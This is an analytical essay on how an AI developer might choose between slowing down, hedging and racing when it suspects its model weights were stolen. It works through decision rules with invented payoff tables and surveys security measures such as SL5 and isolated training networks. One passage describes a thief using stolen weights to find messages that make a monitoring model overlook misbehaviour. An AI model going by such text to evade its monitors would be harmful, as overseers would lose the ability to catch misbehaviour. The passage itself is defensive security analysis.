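A developer that trusts its estimate of the probability of theft can compare it with a threshold and act. But the estimate depends on guesses about whether a state has tried to steal the weights and how likely the developer was to notice. A careful security team may say only that the probability is between 10 and 70 per cent. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing with such a wide range, and these rules lead to different policies.

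### Adding a hedge

The developer can also hedge between slowing down and racing, for example by testing its model in short stages while it tightens security and keeps looking for signs of theft. The table adds invented payoffs for hedging to the original payoffs for the other two policies.

| | The weights are secret | A rival has stolen the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 100 | 20 |
| Hedge | 80 | 35 |
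| Race | 40 | 50 |

The hedge is never the best policy in hindsight. It scores 20 points less than slowing down if the weights are secret, and 15 points less than racing if a rival has them. It is still better than choosing between the other two by coin toss, which would average 70 points with secret weights and 35 after a theft.

Some compromises fail that test. If the hedge yielded only 70 and 30, then at every probability of theft, either slowing down or racing would have a higher expected payoff. A developer that halves its tests but never finishes the security work could easily end up with such a compromise.

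With the payoffs in the table, the best policy for a known probability is easy to find.

| Probability of theft | Slow down | Hedge | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 75.5 | 41 |
| 26% | 79.2 | 68.3 | 42.6 |
| 60% | 52 | 53 | 46 |
| 70% | 44 | 48.5 | 47 |
| 80% | 36 | 44 | 48 |

Slowing down has the highest expected payoff when the probability of theft is below about 57 per cent, the hedge does between 57 and 73 per cent, and racing does above that. Without the hedge, the switch from slowing down to racing came at 67 per cent. A developer that trusts the earlier figure of 26 per cent should therefore slow down, since hedging would lower its expected payoff by about 11 points.

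A developer that can only give a range for the probability of theft could use the average. If it thinks every probability from 10 to 70 per cent is equally likely, the average is 40 per cent, and slowing down yields 68 points against 62 for the hedge. The usual objection is that "equally likely" is itself a guess and hides how little the developer knows, since a developer that cannot settle on a figure ends up acting exactly like one with good evidence for 40 per cent.

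### Planning for the worst case

A developer can choose a policy without knowing any probabilities by using the maximin rule, which is to pick the policy whose worst possible payoff is highest. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) reports that the statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule in 1950 because he was concerned about how to specify probabilities. The worst payoff is 20 for slowing down, 35 for the hedge and 40 for racing, so a developer following the rule should race.

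Another statistician, Leonard Savage, called this rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951. A developer following it would still race even if slowing down with secret weights yielded a million points instead of 100. The rule can also lead people to ignore evidence. *Econometrics For Decision Making* points out that a doctor who used maximin to choose between treatments would disregard the trial results. Likewise, a developer whose excellent monitoring had reduced the probability of theft to 1 per cent would still race. It would change its mind only if it had proof that nobody had stolen the weights, which it can't get.

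Racing also wins only narrowly under maximin. If better preparation raised the hedge's payoff after a theft from 35 to 41, the hedge would win instead. If the rival could steal every new model, so that racing yielded only 10 points after a theft, racing would have the lowest worst-case payoff of the three policies. People who call racing the cautious response to a suspected theft are assuming that racing would still have value after one.

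### The smallest regret

Savage's rule compares policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best policy would have done in the same circumstances. The developer finds the largest regret each policy could produce and picks the policy for which it is smallest.

| | Regret if the weights are secret | Regret if a rival has stolen them | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0 | 30 | 30 |
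| Hedge | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Race | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Under this rule, called minimax regret, the developer chooses the hedge. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse it with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases. Regret measures how much the developer loses by not knowing the truth. After a theft, no policy yields more than 50 points, so slowing down has a regret of only 30 points, even though it yields 80 points less than it would if the weights were secret.

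The standard objection to this rule is that adding an option can change how it ranks the others. Suppose a treaty forbids racing, so the developer can only slow down or hedge. The best payoff after a theft falls from 50 to 35. The largest regret falls to 15 for slowing down and stays at 20 for the hedge, so the rule picks slowing down. If the treaty lapses, the rule switches to the hedge, even though the developer doesn't race in either case. Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option shouldn't affect the choice among the rest.

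Such reversals are very common, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022). The rule can also produce a cycle when it compares policies two at a time, ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. This requires at least three possible states of the world, such as no theft, theft of an old checkpoint and theft of the newest one.

*Econometrics For Decision Making* concludes that Chernoff's objection isn't a good enough reason to reject the rule. The reversal in this example is at least understandable, because slowing down after a theft gave up 30 points if the developer could have raced but only 15 if it couldn't. But whoever draws up the list of options can still steer the result by adding one that nobody would carry out, so the list should contain only policies the developer would seriously consider.

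Applied directly to the table, minimax regret also doesn't use the probability of theft, so it leads to the hedge whether that probability is 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

### Using the whole range

In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a foundation for a rule that uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The developer starts with the probabilities of theft it considers possible, works out each policy's lowest expected payoff across them, and picks the policy whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

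If the probability of theft is between 10 and 70 per cent, slowing down and hedging both do worst at 70 per cent, where slowing down yields 44 and hedging yields 48.5. Racing does worst at 10 per cent, where it yields 41. The rule therefore picks hedging, because its worst payoff is the highest of the three. The rule is equivalent to maximising the expected payoff when the range is a single probability, and to maximin when the range is 0 to 100 per cent.

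Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from a list of assumptions about a person's preferences. The most distinctive, uncertainty aversion, is that someone who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, if an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, a person might not care whether to bet on red or black, but prefer to let a coin choose the colour, because the coin guarantees an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

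The rule's result depends too heavily on the ends of the range. If the lower end stays at 10 per cent, the developer should slow down when the upper end is below 57 per cent, hedge when it is between 57 and 87 per cent, and race when it is higher. A manager who wants to race can justify it just by insisting that nobody can rule out 90 per cent. The security team should therefore have to defend the upper end with evidence, as it would a single estimate.

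The rule can also stop a developer from learning. Halpern and Leung (2013) discuss this problem in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. It arises when a decision-maker updates every probability in the set separately. Suppose the developer thinks its detection rate could be anything from zero to 90 per cent. If it is 90 per cent, silence lowers a 70 per cent probability of theft to 19 per cent. If it is zero, the probability stays at 70 per cent, so the upper end of the range never moves, however long the silence lasts. Halpern and Leung propose giving each probability a weight, so that the less plausible ones count for less.

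### Stress-testing the policies

Researchers at RAND took a different approach to problems such as climate change, where forecasts are unreliable. In their method, robust decision making, analysts use computers to test strategies against a huge number of plausible futures, rather than starting with a best estimate, and then look for the futures that matter to the decision (Lempert, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, 2019). If a strategy fails in some of those futures, they can try to repair it and test it again.

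A small example shows how this differs from applying a formula. The table splits theft into four cases, again with invented payoffs.

| What happened | Slow down | Hedge | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has stolen the weights | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| A rival has a copy but can barely run it | 90 | 75 | 40 |
| A rival has a copy and can make full use of it | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| A rival would use a pause to gain a lasting military advantage | −100 | −20 | 50 |
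| A rival can steal every new model | 20 | 30 | 10 |

The hedge is within 20 points of the best policy in every row except the fourth, where it falls 70 points short. If it falls short there because the first stage of testing is so long that the rival has won by the first review, the developer can shorten the stage or decide in advance what would end it early.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommend this kind of adaptive strategy in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. *Iterative Steps of Robust Decision Making*, which applies the method to water supplies, divides such a strategy into things to do now, "signposts to monitor", and steps to put off until the signposts show they are needed. One aim is to avoid choices that planners can't undo and may regret, such as paying for a new water source that turns out to be unnecessary.

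Critics can fairly say the method doesn't settle which policy to choose. The analysts decide which futures to include and how bad a result they can accept. If they leave out the fourth row, the hedge looks safe. If they include it, they still have to decide how much to spend repairing the hedge for a case that may be very unlikely, and they can hardly do that without some idea of its probability.

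Unlike the average, however, the five rows show that the developer needs to know how the rival would use a stolen model at least as much as whether the theft happened.

### What it would be worth to know

Suppose the probability of theft is 60 per cent and a perfect search could reveal the truth before the developer chose a policy. The developer would slow down if the weights were secret and race if they weren't. Its average payoff would be

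0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70.

Without the search, the developer's best policy is to hedge, which averages 53 points. Knowing whether the model was stolen would add 17 points, so the developer should sacrifice up to 17 points for the search. If the probability of theft were 26 per cent, the search would add only about 8 points, because the developer would slow down anyway and would usually be right. The search is most valuable near 57 per cent, where slowing down and hedging are equally good.

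A real search misses some thefts. The next table assumes that the search raises no false alarms and that, after the search, the developer picks the policy with the highest expected payoff.

| Share of thefts the search finds | Average payoff | Value of the search |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 61 | 8 |
| 90% | 68.2 | 15.2 |
| 100% | 70 | 17 |

In the second row, 30 of 100 developers find a theft and race. The other 70 find nothing and put the probability of theft at 43 per cent, which is low enough for them to slow down. A search that misses half of all thefts is worth nearly half as much as a perfect one.

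False alarms reduce the value of a search. If a search finds 90 per cent of thefts but also raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the developers that have lost nothing, it is worth 12.8 points instead of 15.2.

### A game of hidden takeovers

A developer may face an intruder who keeps coming back. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of something like a password or a computer network. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, such as changing the password or breaking in, but neither can see the other's moves. A player learns who was in control only by moving, and wastes the move if it was already in control. Each player's score is the share of time it spends in control minus the average cost of its moves.

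Suppose the defender replaces its access keys once a month and the attacker breaks in every four months, on an unrelated schedule. Each break-in lasts half a month on average, so the attacker is in control an eighth of the time. If a break-in costs the attacker as much as a month of control is worth, the attacker loses more than it gains. In the game, a defender who moves often enough can make the attacker give up, if the defender's moves cost much less than the attacker's.

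The timing of key changes also matters. If the defender always changes the keys on the first of the month, an attacker who knows this can break in on the second and keep access for nearly the whole month. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can remove this advantage by changing the keys at suitably random intervals. They also find that any information about the other side's moves helps, which is a reason to monitor even when monitoring can't catch everything.

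The game describes a fight over a network well, but it fits model weights poorly because it assumes that the defender's next move restores control. Van Dijk and colleagues apply it to hackers who want lasting control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission", and copying a file is a one-time mission. In the example, an attacker who controls the network for an eighth of the time scores badly, but the same attacker would get almost every model if the developer finished a new checkpoint every four months and copying one took a day. New keys can shut the attacker out of the network, but the stolen copy stays useful until there is a better model.

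The game fits better if copying is slow. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 2.8 terabytes. If the developer caps all outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, a thief needs at least 32 days to copy the model. A developer that removes intruders every few weeks would usually interrupt the copying, but a thief who returned before the developer replaced the model could still copy the rest.

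### Designing for a breach

A hedge should consist of measures that help in at least one of the two states and do little damage in the other. Designing systems as if an intruder were already inside is one such measure, and it needs almost no justification. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend assuming "repeated total compromise", including the theft of secret keys. They quote the head of the NSA's information assurance directorate as saying that the agency assumes intruders have already compromised parts of its systems.

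Cryptographers have followed a related principle since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The only secret is then the key, which is small and easy to replace. Model weights are large and extremely expensive to replace, so a developer can't apply the principle to them, but it can make as little as possible depend on their secrecy.

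If a developer uses one model both to do research and to monitor other AI agents for dangerous behaviour, a thief with a copy can search privately for messages that make the model misbehave or overlook misbehaviour, then try them on the developer's own systems. A separately trained monitor, kept on different machines, would make that search much less useful. If nobody has stolen the weights, the developer has paid for a second model it didn't strictly need, though that model may catch mistakes that the first would make in its research and repeat as a monitor.

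### Protecting the next model

The developer can protect its next checkpoint better without knowing whether the last one was stolen. If the weights are still secret, better protection makes a first theft less likely. If a rival already has them, it makes a newer checkpoint harder to steal, so the rival's copy becomes outdated. The German navy's fourth Enigma rotor similarly improved security whether or not the Allies had already broken the three-rotor cipher.

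The new system must not depend on the old one, because that dependence let the codebreakers back in. Cleaning the existing network may leave a hidden way in, so a developer who suspects an intruder may be safer training the next model on machines that have never been connected to that network, with new accounts and new keys. Staff will want to keep their old tools and passwords to save time, but every exception gives the intruder a chance to enter the new system.

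This part of the hedge doesn't affect the existing copy, so it helps most against a rival with too few chips to improve that copy quickly.

### Pausing in stages

The developer can divide its four months of tests into four stages and review the evidence of theft after each one. In the earlier example of a hidden theft, the full pause left the developer two months behind, but if it had discovered the theft at the first review, it could have resumed a month ahead.

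How much the reviews help depends on how likely they are to discover a theft. If each review has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a theft that earlier ones missed, the developer ends up about half a month behind on average, instead of two months. If the chance is only 5 per cent, it still ends up 1.7 months behind. Each review should therefore include a new source of evidence, such as a fresh search by outsiders or a briefing from an intelligence agency, because reading the same logs again is unlikely to help.

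If the weights are secret, the developer can still complete all four months of testing, so the reviews take only some staff time and cause an occasional false alarm. The developer can reduce the damage from an early stop by running the most informative tests first. A test that is much more likely than the others to reveal that the model is dangerous should run in the first month.

Spending on detection is worthwhile even when it finds nothing, provided the developer knows how likely the search was to find a theft. If the search does find one, the developer may have to keep quiet about it for a while. Van Dijk and colleagues note that a defender who has spotted an intruder will try to hide the fact, because the intruder would otherwise change methods and escape detection.

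### Warning the government early

In the earlier example, telling the government about a possible theft was worthwhile at a probability of only 2 per cent. If the weights were stolen, officials may have evidence that the developer lacks. If the weights are still secret, the developer has lost little by reporting its suspicion, and officials can help to establish that the suspicious event was harmless.

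For *AI Security Priorities*, researchers asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible improvements in AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. For cost-effectiveness, shared plans for responding to incidents came third and information sharing came sixth. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, so their wider list of things to buy deserves some caution. Sharing information and agreeing on a response plan are among the cheaper items on that list.

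A useful early report would cover both suspected thefts and the kinds of theft the developer's monitoring couldn't detect, so that officials know what to look for abroad. Because the report would also be valuable to a spy, the developer needs a secure way to send it.

### Agreeing on triggers

A trigger is an advance agreement about what evidence will change the policy. The developer might agree to cut its tests short if an intelligence agency reports that a particular institute is running its model, or if a suspect model responds to the secret phrase. It might agree to complete the tests if the only new evidence is a jump in a rival's benchmark scores.

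Setting triggers in advance helps whether or not the weights have been stolen. If the weights are still secret, triggers keep the developer from cancelling four months of tests because of a rumour. After a theft, triggers make good evidence harder to explain away for managers who have publicly promised a pause. The triggers should also cover when to lift restrictions. For example, a developer that tightens access after an alarm can set the restrictions to lapse after six months unless someone presents new evidence, a limit that James Angleton's search for a mole in the CIA lacked.

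A rival that learned the triggers could plant evidence of a theft to make the developer rush, or avoid the one action that would end the pause. The developer can tell the public that the triggers exist and show the details to its government without publishing them.

No list of triggers will cover every case, and a trigger that makes sense now may be wrong within months. But if the rule is written down, anyone who wants to depart from it at least has to explain why.

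### The price of stronger security

Protection against a state is the most expensive part of the hedge. Besides the isolated systems and restricted access that could slow research, Brianna Rosen wants companies to control their suppliers more strictly. Mehta reports that Rosen also thinks companies need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government.

For example, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, would keep models that need the highest protection in "weight enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections. Each enclave would be in a single building. Staff couldn't write and run code interactively inside it, because all code would first need testing and a cryptographic signature. A physical limit on outgoing data would make it hard to remove the weights even if every other defence failed.

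Legitimate transfers above that limit would have to go by encrypted disk. This could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, or require a very different training method. The surrounding rooms would have no wireless devices and, with rare exceptions, no windows. Two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times, and one of them would escort any visitor.

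Some of the necessary equipment doesn't exist yet. The draft calls for chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on the computer's main processor for this protection, and commercial designs generally aren't meant to withstand physical attack. New chip features take years to develop. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough to keep out a state's agents.

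The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft, asks companies to prepare now rather than adopt all of this immediately. It wants them to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as buildings and hardware. This is a hedge, because a developer pays for the preparations now and accepts the daily restrictions only if it needs them.

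But six months is a long time when, as in the running example, a thief has the stolen model working after two. A developer that waits for proof of a theft before switching on SL5 will leave everything it builds in the next six months under the defences that have just failed. So it should switch on SL5 at a much lower probability of theft than it would need to cancel its safety tests.

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, the group's co-leader, Thiergart (2025), said that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". American security clearances take too long for the industry, many of its technical staff aren't US citizens, and few leading engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. Thiergart also asked whether a company could let anyone use a model at SL5 at all.

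RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could build SL5 data centers for running finished models today with proven technology. Hardware would let data flow in only one direction at certain points, the software would be fixed, and connections and physical access would be very limited. RAND recommends these data centers for national security, emergency services and trials. They wouldn't suit a company that serves millions of customers or changes its models every day.

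Protecting research ideas is even more burdensome than protecting weights, because ideas exist in conversations and people's memories as well as in files. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) expect the top levels of security to conflict more sharply with productivity for ideas than for weights, and think companies may need the government's help. They add that a company could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas. That would be a sensible compromise for a developer whose main fear is a stolen model, but it would leave a well-equipped rival free to learn the methods and train its own model.

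Suppose strict security slows the developer by 10 per cent, the loss that Aschenbrenner was willing to accept. The developer then loses 1.2 months of progress a year. In the earlier example of a rival that improves a stolen model at half the developer's pace, preventing the theft of later checkpoints added about five months to the lead over a year. By this rough calculation, strict security is worth the delay if there is more than a 24 per cent chance that it will prevent such a series of thefts.

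| Loss of pace | Progress lost in a year | Chance of preventing the thefts at which security pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 12% |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 24% |
| 25% | 3 months | 60% |
| 50% | 6 months | None |

The table counts only the lead over one rival. It understates the value of security because it omits the harm criminals could do with a stolen model, and it understates the cost because it omits spending on buildings and guards. Nobody has measured how much SL5 would slow a leading developer, and the true slowdown could fall in any of these rows.

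A company also has less reason than its country to pay for the hedge, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Public money would make the hedge cheaper for the developer, and a legal requirement would keep a careful company from losing ground to domestic competitors that spend less on security.

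Moving to an isolated network is most disruptive in the middle of a training run, so a developer can reduce the disruption by making the move during a pause. If researchers have already stopped to test a model, the security team can use those months to build the network for training the next one.
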